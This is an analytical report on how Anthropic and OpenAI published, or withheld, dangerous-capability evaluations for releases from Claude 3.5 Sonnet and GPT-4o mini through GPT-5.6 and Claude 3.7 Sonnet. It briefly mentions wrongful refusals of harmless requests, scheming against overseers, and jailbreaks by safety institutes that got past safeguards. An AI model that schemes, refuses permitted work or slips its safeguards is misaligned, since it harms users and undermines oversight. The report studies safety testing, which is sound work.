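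In the May report, Anthropic said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The report also included a forecast, which a commenter quoted under *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Staff informally estimated that, after three more months of better elicitation and no further pretraining, Opus would have a 30% chance of crossing the "yellow line" for autonomy, a 30% chance of crossing at least one for CBRN and a 5% chance for cyber.

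A yellow line is the test result beyond which Anthropic can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. An Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that if a model crossed one, the company would have to pause training and deployment. The pause would last until stronger protections were in place or new tests showed that the model was still below the "red line", the level that requires those protections.

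Together these estimates imply about a 53% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95) of crossing at least one yellow line if the three risks were independent. If they were not, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The employee, who had contributed to the forecast, warned against putting much confidence in the 30% figures because they partly reflected uncertainty about where Anthropic would draw the lines in the next round.

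Even with that caution, the forecast makes the missing June scores more important, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a little over three months after Opus and was more capable in the relevant areas. Anthropic reported that the model had not exceeded the thresholds, but not how close it had come. It also did not explain whether the June "thresholds of concern" were the old yellow lines. The stated consequence of crossing one was now milder, at least in wording, as it would lead to a meeting of experts rather than directly to a pause.

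Because Anthropic had published the Opus thresholds, outsiders could also debate whether they were good ones. Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of treating its original ASL-3 threshold for autonomy as merely a yellow line. He withdrew the accusation after another commenter pointed out that the 2023 policy defined the threshold by a general kind of task and gave the five tasks only as examples.

The commenter still thought the yellow line was poor. A model able to do just over half of all such tasks could easily pass two or fewer of the five and so stay below the line. If the model had an independent, even chance of passing each task, this would happen half the time. Anthropic counted a task as passed after one success in ten attempts, which makes this outcome less likely. Nobody outside the company could check the June thresholds this way.

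### The three-month condition

Anthropic said its policy did not formally require the tests, citing only the 4x condition. The 2023 policy also called for an evaluation every three months, which Anthropic did not mention in the addendum.

Anthropic has not published exact dates for the Opus tests. According to the model card, testers worked in several rounds, the last of which included a model "very close to the final released candidate". The Claude 3 family came out in early March 2024. If testing ended by then, the three months ended in early June, about two weeks before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024), published on 20 May, still described the Opus evaluations as the company's most recent.

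In the same post, Anthropic restated the calendar condition as a promise to "re-test our most capable model every 3 months". By June, its most capable model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so under this wording the policy probably required the tests that Anthropic presented as going beyond it.

Anthropic's statement has two possible defences. The first is that the calendar condition was ambiguous. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether it applied during training or only afterwards. If it applied only afterwards, Anthropic could have met it by testing Opus again. The second is that Anthropic wrote only about the "full evaluation protocol", and perhaps a three-monthly check could be lighter. But the 2023 policy put both conditions in one sentence and required the same evaluation under each, for the capabilities of the next safety level.

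In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late. In its fuller list of lapses, it called these tests its "most recent evaluations". In the same round, it had replaced the policy's example autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although the text could be read to require an update.

Anthropic did not specify which model or month it meant by "most recent". The June round is a good candidate because Opus had been given the five example tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given coding tests instead, which matches the change of tasks. A deadline in early June also fits the model's release on June 20. It could also have been a round in September.

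Anthropic seems to have counted the June tests in its three-monthly series, either as the late round itself or as the round from which it measured the next deadline, unless it ran other rounds that it never reported. On the same page, it referred readers to its overviews of Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its "past capability assessments". Its June statement that its rule did not require the tests was therefore accurate about compute but probably wrong about the policy as a whole.

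Anthropic did test the model, so the fault lies mainly in its explanation. The error still affected what readers could expect, because a one-page account is easier to justify for voluntary tests than for required ones. Anthropic was more careful later. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for Claude Opus 4.1, goes through both the compute and the time condition of Anthropic's newer policy, finds that the model met neither, and only then describes the tests as voluntary.

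The review's finding that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques is harder to assess. Anthropic had recorded this lapse in an internal report and considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. Stein-Perlman did not believe the risk was low, given what the company had written about Opus, though he agreed that better elicitation would probably not have taken the models over the thresholds. A member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team replied that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low. If the lapse concerned the June round, scores and thresholds in the addendum would have let readers check how far below the thresholds the model was.

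### How much changed below 4x

Anthropic published one result that shows how much a model can improve without reaching the compute condition. The result comes from an internal coding test based on real changes that programmers made to open-source software. The model receives a description of a bug fix or new feature, explores the code, edits several files (usually three or four), and can run and correct its work. It succeeds only if the finished code passes tests it cannot see.

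| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Opus on this test, while Opus had scored 17 points higher than the previous generation's middle model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic described its autonomy evaluation as similar to this test, so the gain was in a skill it was monitoring for safety reasons.

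Anthropic may still have applied the 4x condition correctly. Skill at fixing software is not dangerous in itself, and fine-tuning can improve performance on one kind of task much more than it improves general ability. If Anthropic estimated effective compute from a general measure, such as how well the model predicts text, a large gain in coding might barely change the estimate. Anthropic had included the three-month condition in its policy to catch such improvements.

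## GPT-4o mini, July 2024: safety described through the larger model

OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini on 18 July 2024 without publishing any dangerous-capability results for it. Instead, it described the model's safety by referring to GPT-4o, the larger model it had launched on 13 May. It had not yet published its full assessment of GPT-4o. By comparison, Anthropic had published a single page on its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June.

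### What OpenAI published at launch

In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o mini had "the same safety mitigations built-in as GPT-4o, which we carefully assessed" under the Preparedness Framework. The word "which" could refer to GPT-4o or to the mitigations, but in either case OpenAI did not say that it had assessed GPT-4o mini.

OpenAI added that more than 70 outside experts, in fields such as social psychology and misinformation, had tested GPT-4o for risks, and that it had used their findings to improve both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It promised the details in "the forthcoming GPT-4o system card and Preparedness scorecard".

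OpenAI's main mitigations were filtering material such as hate speech and spam out of the training data and using human feedback to train the model to follow the company's policies. GPT-4o mini was also the first model in OpenAI's service for developers to use the instruction hierarchy, a training method that teaches a model which instructions to obey when they conflict, so that a user cannot easily override the application's developer.

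OpenAI reported many ordinary test results for GPT-4o mini, including 82.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 87.2% on HumanEval, a set of coding problems. But it covered none of the six points of a full disclosure. It named no dangerous domain, test method, score or threshold for the small model and drew no conclusion about the model's risk level.

OpenAI may still have tested GPT-4o mini internally, and its Preparedness team may have included a rating in one of its monthly internal reports. Readers could not tell from the launch post whether either had happened.

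### Three weeks without the promised card

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, it summarised its findings by saying that the model did not score above Medium risk in any category. Critics objected that OpenAI was taking credit for following its framework without having published its evaluations, a report on the results or even a scorecard. They regarded publishing the scorecard as an explicit commitment, but in the framework OpenAI promised only to maintain one and implied that the public would see it.

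The complaint about timing is stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after GPT-4o launched and 21 days after GPT-4o mini did. For those three weeks, OpenAI based its public case for the small model's safety on an assessment that outsiders could not read. OpenAI did not explain the delay in the July post.

Work on GPT-4o's voice features explains some of the delay. The card focuses on speech, and outside testers were still working with versions of the model in late June. But OpenAI could probably have published the text ratings in May, since most of the dangerous-capability evaluations concerned text and OpenAI wrote that it had completed a final round of them before launch.

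### GPT-4o's ratings

OpenAI rated GPT-4o in four categories before safeguards. Its framework takes the highest category as the overall score, so the model was Medium overall.

| Category | Rating | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Borderline Medium | Text was more persuasive than professional human writing in 3 of 12 cases, but not overall; voice was less persuasive than people |
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts per task, solved 19% of high-school, 0% of university-level and 1% of professional hacking challenges |
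| Biological threats | Low | 69% on questions about hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, plus a trial with experts and novices |
| Model autonomy | Low | 0% on self-replication tasks in 100 trials; 19% on a set of real software problems |

In the biology trial, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. This design can separate the model's capabilities from the effect of safety training on its answers. OpenAI published the pass rates in a chart but did not discuss in the text how much the model had helped.

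Two outside organisations tested GPT-4o after its text version was public. METR ran it on 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results.

All these ratings and results are for GPT-4o. In the card, OpenAI neither gave GPT-4o mini a Preparedness rating nor argued that GPT-4o's ratings also applied to it. The card provided the missing information about GPT-4o but nothing new about the dangerous capabilities of GPT-4o mini.

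### Shared safeguards and separate capabilities

Because safeguards are separate from capabilities, OpenAI's 2023 framework graded risk both before and after safeguards. The company planned to use the score before safeguards to decide how heavily to protect a model against theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. A statement that two models have the same safeguards gives no information about their scores before safeguards.

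It is also weak evidence for the second, because the same safety training can work better on one model than on another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on three models of different sizes, all trained to avoid overwriting users' data. On a test of this behaviour, the largest scored 0.83 and the smallest 0.73.

The most serious problem was fine-tuning. OpenAI announced in the launch post that customers would be able to fine-tune GPT-4o mini "in the coming days". Training a model on new data can add skills and may weaken its refusals, so the safeguards OpenAI described for the launched model would not necessarily hold in customers' fine-tuned versions.

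In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for misuse as the "worst known case". It published no such result for GPT-4o mini, although it was about to let customers fine-tune the model themselves.

OpenAI describes GPT-4o mini on its developer site as "ideal for fine-tuning" and suggests training it on GPT-4o's answers to get similar results at a lower cost. This narrows the gap between the two models on a chosen task but is unlikely to take the small model far beyond GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's ratings would still be a useful guide. They are less useful if the customer's training data comes from elsewhere, such as a collection of expert material on hacking.

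It is debatable how fully OpenAI kept its promise even for GPT-4o. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the later framework, accuses the company of ignoring the part about fine-tuned versions. That goes too far, because OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o card that it had used "custom training where relevant", and the research version in the biology trial is an example. But training a model not to refuse is a smaller step than training it for a particular misuse, and OpenAI described none of the latter in its account of the GPT-4o evaluations.

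### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI could have made a better argument than the one it published by saying that GPT-4o mini was weaker than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini scored 87.2% on HumanEval, while GPT-4o scored 90.2% in the comparison Anthropic published in June. If GPT-4o was safe to deploy, a model somewhat worse in every area should have been too.

The argument is strong because GPT-4o was far from a High rating, the level at which OpenAI's rules would have blocked its release. To rate High in cybersecurity, a model had to develop attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional challenges. To reach that level, GPT-4o mini would have needed to be far better than GPT-4o at hacking while being worse at ordinary programming, which is hard to believe. The argument is similarly strong for autonomy, where GPT-4o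 completed none of the self-replication tasks.

The argument is weakest for persuasion. GPT-4o was already on the border of Medium, and OpenAI was concerned in its framework that a model could produce persuasive content at almost no cost. GPT-4o mini was about a tenth of the price of earlier frontier models. It also ranked above GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. Those votes measure preference rather than persuasion, but a small model can evidently please readers more than its exam scores suggest. Even so, a Medium rating would not have stopped the release.

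Releasing GPT-4o mini was therefore probably sound under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI could have explained why in a short paragraph, with a few scores from the automated tests it had already built for GPT-4o. Those tests would also have revealed any unexpected capabilities.

### o3-mini: a small model with its own evaluations

Six months later, OpenAI documented another small model, o3-mini, very differently. o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Its system card, dated 31 January 2025, includes a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations, with results for both the released model and a research version without the safety training (OpenAI, 2025).

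OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion, CBRN and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium on autonomy, a level the larger o1 had not reached. The version of o3-mini without safeguards also did better than the corresponding version of o1 when experts compared their answers to questions about biological threats. o1 did better on other tests, including one on virology.

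o3-mini also shows how quickly a small model can overtake an older flagship. It solved 61% of high-school, 21% of university-level and 21% of professional hacking challenges, against GPT-4o's 19%, 0% and 1%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had revised the challenges and allowed o3-mini twelve attempts instead of ten and twice as many rounds of tool use. The difference is still large.

One result shows why OpenAI tested the model without its safeguards. In a task to order DNA through a web browser, the research version succeeded 92% of the time, while the released version never did, most likely because it refused.

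OpenAI was also fairly open about which version of the model it had tested. Outside testers and two persuasion studies with human participants had used a near-final checkpoint, a version saved shortly before training ended. The released model had the same base with some small later improvements. OpenAI judged that the conclusions still held and said it had run all other evaluations on the final model.

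That last statement was not quite accurate. In the section on autonomy, OpenAI disclosed that o3-mini's best result on a set of real software problems came from another non-final checkpoint, which solved 61% of them with OpenAI's internal tools. The launch version solved 39% with a simpler set-up, below o1's 48%. OpenAI gave performance on this test as the reason for the Medium rating on autonomy, so the rating probably depended a good deal on a version that it did not release. Relying on that version was cautious, since its higher score pushed the rating up, and OpenAI's disclosure let readers see this.

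OpenAI warned in the card that all its results were a lower bound on what the model could do. That warning applies to GPT-4o's ratings, and therefore to any conclusion about GPT-4o mini drawn from them.

### The 2025 framework and its scope

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta framework with a version that says much more about which releases need testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in an earlier report on safeguards. The examples include:

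- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally;
- a significant change in how customers can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, if the earlier reports no longer fit the new situation;
- incremental updates or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

Developers train a distilled model on the outputs of a larger one. According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. In doubtful cases, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

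GPT-4o mini would probably have fallen outside this scope. It was weaker than GPT-4o, which was well below High in three categories, and OpenAI had dropped the fourth, persuasion, from the framework. The new rules thus provide the argument that was missing in July 2024. They are also somewhat circular, because a developer has to measure a small model before it can tell whether its capabilities are unexpectedly high, and OpenAI did not specify in the rule what that first measurement should be. Ordinary benchmarks may be enough when the larger model is far below the threshold, but not when it is close.

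OpenAI also narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. It now committed to testing a version that rarely refuses, and mentioned fine-tuning for cases where it plans to release a model's weights. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as writing that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler welcomed the update overall. In a further comment in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he acknowledged that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary, and thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. His complaint was that OpenAI should have been clearer about what it had removed.

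OpenAI promised to publish its results for "major deployments", including the scope of the tests, the capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying, but did not define "major" in that promise. The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company had already published such findings with the releases of GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The list omits GPT-4o mini but includes o3-mini, so OpenAI did not exclude models merely because they were small. OpenAI published the findings for GPT-4o almost three months after the model's release, not with it.

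### GPT-4.1: no system card at all

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as the new framework and published no safety report for it. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When CyberScoop asked for more detail, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework's scope and to a 2023 post limiting OpenAI's voluntary commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

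The first part of this answer is reasonable. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework, the company's advisory group found that neither reasoning model reached High in any category. It would be surprising if GPT-4.1 had, but OpenAI left readers to infer this, as it did with GPT-4o mini.

The second part helps to settle how OpenAI understood its White House commitments, whose scope depends on whether the "current" frontier is fixed at July 2023. OpenAI cited the clause as a reason not to report on GPT-4.1, even though that model was almost certainly more powerful than the GPT-4 of July 2023. OpenAI was therefore treating the frontier as something that moves, a reading that exempts most minor releases.

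Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful recent models. Her criticism is fair as far as publication goes, because a definition of "frontier" is a poor reason not to tell the public which tests a company did or did not run, though it may be a good way to decide where expensive tests are most useful.

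Protections that work on one model may not work on its successor, as a test by SplxAI shows. This is relevant to the earlier claim about shared safeguards. SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems, gave GPT-4.1 the safety instructions it had written for GPT-4o in the role of a financial adviser. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow intentional misuse. It did better after SplxAI's staff spent four to five hours writing new instructions. The test covered safeguards, not dangerous capabilities, and SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding problems.

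### Small models from GPT-5 to GPT-6

After GPT-4.1, OpenAI generally included small models in its published safety documents. Its GPT-5 card lists gpt-5-main-mini as the successor to GPT-4o mini. The main text focuses on the two principal models, and evaluations of the others are in an appendix.

OpenAI used the shorter format for an update in November 2025. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safeguards as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5. OpenAI had described GPT-4o mini's safeguards in a similar way, but this time the full card for the earlier models was already public, and OpenAI added updated measurements for the new models.

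GPT-5.4 mini followed in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, it scored close to the full GPT-5.4 on several tests, including a set of software problems (54.4% against 57.7%) and tasks that involve operating a computer (72.1% against 75.0%). It was further behind on command-line terminal tasks (60.0% against 75.1%). OpenAI published a system card addendum for GPT-5.4 mini and nano.

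By then, the argument that a smaller model was safe because a stronger one was had become less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) describes the larger model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. If a flagship is above a threshold, a slightly weaker model may be above or below it, so the developer has to test the weaker model or treat it as dangerous. OpenAI's documentation still had gaps. For example, the GPT-5.4 card did not cover the more expensive Pro version.

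OpenAI was cautious with GPT-5.6, treating all three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. It published many results for each size but ran some tests only on Sol, the largest, such as a forecast of how often the model would produce forbidden content in real use. The timing had also changed. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when only a small group of trusted partners had access to the model, and the full card on 9 July.

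OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers both GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, the default voice model for free users. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site listed one addendum for an October update to GPT-6 Luna and another for GPT-6.1 Terra.

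## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: a new ability under an old name

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model with the same name, price and speed. The new version could operate a computer through its screen, an ability Anthropic had not offered before. Anthropic tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release and found it stronger in every domain, but published no scores. It also said the model had not triggered its full evaluation protocol. A week earlier, Anthropic had adopted a policy that set a six-month limit between comprehensive assessments.

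### What changed

To use a computer, the model receives a screenshot, chooses an action and returns a command, such as moving the cursor, clicking or typing. Anthropic offered this ability to developers as a public beta and warned that it was "at times cumbersome and error-prone".

On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in web and desktop applications, the model completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best AI system and about 72% for people. When Anthropic improved the prompt and let the model take 50 steps instead of 15, its score rose to 22%. The standard set-up had therefore understated what a patient user could get from the same model.

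The other gains were uneven:

| Test | Original, June 2024 | Upgrade, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real faults in open-source software) | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | 64% | 78% |
| Simulated airline customer service | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 90.4% | 90.5% |

The model improved most at tasks that take many steps and hardly at all in general knowledge. Its training data ended in April 2024, as the original's had. Both facts suggest that Anthropic gave an existing pretrained model more fine-tuning, although it did not say so. If so, the 4x condition, which concerns pretrained models, may not have covered the improvement at all, leaving only the calendar condition to cover it.

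The upgrade also refused fewer requests. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the second of the year, reports that the new version correctly refused 89.2% of a set of toxic requests, down from 96.4% for the original, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless requests from the same source, down from 11.0%. Anthropic's own testers found its overall rate of harmful answers similar to the original's or slightly lower, so the lower refusal rate does not prove that the model was less safe. But readers could not assume that the safeguards had carried over unchanged.

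### Did computer use change the risks?

Anthropic considered whether computer use required new threat models or tests. It concluded that its existing ones were adequate "at this level of capability" and gave what it called preliminary reasoning for each domain.

Each time, Anthropic made much the same argument, that a would-be attacker, or a model acting alone, needs some other skill more than the ability to click through a website. Anthropic already tests for that skill, so by this reasoning a model that does badly on those tests is not dangerous just because it can use a computer. The argument holds only if the other skill is necessary and the model scores low on it. Anthropic argued for the first condition but published no scores that would let readers check the second.

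Anthropic thought computer use alone was unlikely to add much to extreme CBRN risk "without sufficient performance on knowledge and skills evaluations". This is plausible, because a model that can fill in an order form but gives bad laboratory advice would be of little help to an attacker.

However, the results on those evaluations were less comforting than this wording suggests. Four months later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had surpassed the human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test. Computer use is also relevant to steps that a knowledge test does not measure, such as ordering DNA online, which OpenAI later tested with o3-mini. But in October 2024 the upgraded model failed most everyday computer tasks, so it would have been little help with placing an order, which a person can do without it.

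On cybersecurity, Anthropic first argued that computer use probably adds little to what attackers can do with existing tools. This is the strongest step in its reasoning, because many hacking tools run from a command line and the model could already write commands.

Anthropic then conceded that computer use might help novices run scripts through a graphical interface, but believed that people who need such help probably lack the other knowledge needed to pose an extreme threat. This argument is weaker, because the model can supply some of the missing knowledge. The relevant question is what a novice can do with the model. By February 2025, Anthropic described help to unsophisticated attackers as its main cyber concern below ASL-4, though it was still unsure whether the resulting harm would be catastrophic.

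Anthropic treats software engineering as an early sign of dangerous autonomy, and argued that visual computer use is not on the "critical path" to it. That argument is reasonable for programming, because a model can program entirely through text.

But the October 2024 policy also used its software engineering test as an early warning for models that earn money and use it to run copies of themselves. Such a model would need accounts, payments and rented servers, and many of the websites that provide them are built for people. Anthropic's own testers listed creating accounts in bulk as a possible abuse of computer use, though they did not consider it imminent. Even with computer use, a model that could not do the engineering would fail at other stages. The argument therefore holds while the model's engineering skill is well below the level of concern, but engineering was among the skills that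 had improved most since June.

Anthropic's conclusion was probably right for a model that completed 15% to 22% of ordinary computer tasks, but it is less useful for judging later models. Anthropic expected computer use to improve rapidly "in the coming months" and promised to keep studying how this would affect its threat models and tests. It did not name a score at which its reasoning would stop applying.

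Anthropic dealt with less extreme risks separately. It built classifiers to detect harmful computer use and warned developers about prompt injection, in which an attacker's text diverts the model from its task. It advised them to run the model in a virtual machine, restrict its internet access and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks.

### The frontier-risk tests

Anthropic tested the upgraded model in the same three domains as in June. For CBRN, it ran automated knowledge tests, measured how much the model helped non-experts, set new baselines and had people probe the model manually. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges in five areas, including cryptography and attacks on networks. For autonomy, it gave the model software engineering tasks and checked the code with tests. Anthropic said its threat models, evaluation techniques and elicitation had all improved since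 earlier releases.

Anthropic then reported "stronger capabilities across all domains". The model did better on tests of CBRN knowledge and skill, solved more hacking challenges of certain types, and was more proficient at software engineering. Anthropic judged that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards "at this time".

This account covers two of the six points in a full disclosure, the domains and the conclusion, and gives part of the method. It omits scores, thresholds and any specific description of the elicitation. In June, Anthropic had at least mentioned numerical thresholds set in advance and explained how it allowed for refusals, but it did neither in October.

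Anthropic attributed the increase to "improvements in training and elicitation techniques" without separating the two, so readers also could not tell how much came from each. A large gain from better elicitation would suggest that the June tests had missed something, while a large gain from training would mean that four months of work on an existing product had moved it closer to the thresholds.

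Some numbers came out in February 2025, when Anthropic used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Test | Level of concern in February 2025 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Consistent expert level in every subfield | Above the human baseline | Comparable |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | At or above expert level on more than 80% | Similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better than experts on 17 |
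| Easy hacking challenges | None given | 11 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Medium hacking challenges | Success in three categories, including networks, leads to harder tests | 2 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Cybench (public hacking challenges) | None given | 14 of 34 | 15 of 34 |

Anthropic did not say when it had run these tests on the older model, so they may reflect the methods it used in February rather than in October. All the results except the one for virology support its October judgement. Anthropic did not state whether the virology result met the threshold, which required expert-level performance in every subfield.

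Anthropic also wrote in February that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had crossed no autonomy thresholds beyond those the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached. It did not specify which thresholds, and in October it had not mentioned the earlier model reaching any.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published more figures about the upgraded model than its developer did. They tested it together before release, shared their findings with Anthropic, and published a summary and a technical report on 19 November, four weeks after the launch. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model scored well below human experts on most of the US institute's multiple-choice questions about biological research, but it did better with bioinformatics tools, at times outperforming the experts. The UK institute withheld its biology findings. The model solved 32.5% of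 the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, against 35% for the best of three comparison models, and 36% of the UK institute's apprentice-level challenges, against 29% for the best comparison model. On tasks that involved improving a machine-learning model, it averaged 57% of the best human improvement, while the best comparison model averaged 48%. Using jailbreaks, both institutes could get round the version of the safeguards they tested, the US institute in most cases and the UK institute routinely. They called their findings preliminary because time and resources had been limited.

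### Whether the six-month limit had passed

In the last part of the safety section, Anthropic wrote that its two new models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in its policy. It gave no reason in October, though in June it had cited the 4x condition as the reason for a similar statement.

The six-month period in the 15 October policy starts from the last comprehensive assessment. Claude 3 Opus, the last model Anthropic had said went through the full protocol, was released more than seven months before the upgrade. Whether a new assessment was due therefore depends on which round of tests counts as the last comprehensive assessment.

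| Start of the count | Time to 22 October | Under the 2024 policy (six months) | Under the 2023 policy (three months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, early March | About seven and a half months | Due | Due |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | About four months | Not due | Due |
| A possible unreported round in September | About one month | Not due | Not due |

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic counted from June. A week before the release, Anthropic listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet among its past capability assessments on its policy updates page. On the same page, it called its internal record of weaknesses in some evaluations a "Capability Report", the new policy's name for the report on a comprehensive assessment. If that report covered the June tests, they were effectively a comprehensive assessment, though not labeled as one.

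However, Anthropic had presented the June tests as voluntary, for a model that did not require the full protocol. The new policy also calls for more than the June addendum described, including a forecast of how much the model's results might improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic may have done this work without publishing it. But under this explanation, its October statement is correct only if the June tests involved more than Anthropic told readers at the time.

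Anthropic may instead have had the 2023 policy in mind. It must have done much of the testing before 15 October to finish by the release. The phrase "full evaluation protocol" also comes from the June addendum, whereas the new policy refers to a comprehensive assessment. The October addendum does cite the new policy in its reference list, but this is weak counterevidence because the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card still cited the policy with its September 2023 date.

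Even under the old policy, the three-month interval had run out in September if the count began in June. The statement would then be right only if Anthropic had run another round of tests since, or if it was again considering only the compute condition.

The remaining possibility is that the June tests did not count and a comprehensive assessment was due when the new policy took effect. The compute condition would then also use Claude 3 Opus as its baseline. Claude 3 Opus had solved 22.2% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 49.0% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave no estimate of the difference in effective compute.

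Even this would not establish a breach, because the policy's one-month period for finishing an assessment was only a goal. Anthropic had also tested the upgraded model before release in every domain listed in the policy, and called the evaluations comprehensive. Those tests may have been the required assessment. If so, Anthropic's main shortcoming would be in what it published. Anthropic had promised in the policy to publish a summary of the Capability Report when it deployed such a model, and the addendum's single paragraph of results, without scores or thresholds, would be a poor substitute.

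Anthropic did not explain the statement in the addendum, the launch post or its page of policy updates. The policy is also ambiguous. If the six months apply only to the fine-tuning a particular model has received, the upgrade had at most about four months' worth since its predecessor's release. The Anthropic employee who commented on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* read the limit more strictly, as requiring at least one assessment every six months.

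On that stricter view, six months counted from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June ended on 20 December 2024. Anthropic didn't publish its next detailed assessment until February 2025, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It may still have begun that assessment in time, since it tested snapshots of the model throughout training. It may also have treated the October tests as a voluntary comprehensive assessment, which would have restarted the count. Anthropic could have settled most of these questions with one sentence in the addendum naming its last comprehensive assessment and the date.

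### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card

Anthropic devoted about 19 pages of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card to evaluations under the RSP, compared with about one page on frontier-risk tests and results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October. Both were mid-sized models in the Claude 3 family, so the difference had little to do with the model's size or place in the range.

Anthropic tested six snapshots of the model, including two trained to be helpful without the usual safety training. Different snapshots did best in different domains, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score any snapshot had achieved. The card mostly shows results for the released model. Anthropic did not repeat its trials with human participants on that model, but it checked that the model's automated scores fell within the range of the earlier snapshots.

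Anthropic reported many of the results with a threshold. In one trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others with the model as well. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. External participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's own staff scored 27% and 57%. The uplift was about 2.1x in both groups, below the 2.8x limit of acceptable risk in Anthropic's threat analysis.

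On a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic would rule out ASL-3 capabilities if the model scored below 50% and assume them if it scored above 80%. The model scored 69.7%. It solved 23% of the hardest software problems in SWE-bench Verified, well below the 50% threshold. Anthropic concluded that ASL-2 safeguards were still enough, but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

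Anthropic still withheld some CBRN thresholds and results as sensitive, and did not publish the results of nuclear and radiological evaluations conducted under its partnership with the US Department of Energy. It also did not say which condition in its policy had triggered the assessment. The card's final section repeats the October commitment to regular testing almost word for word, but omits the clause about the full evaluation protocol.

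### What the later policies require for an upgrade

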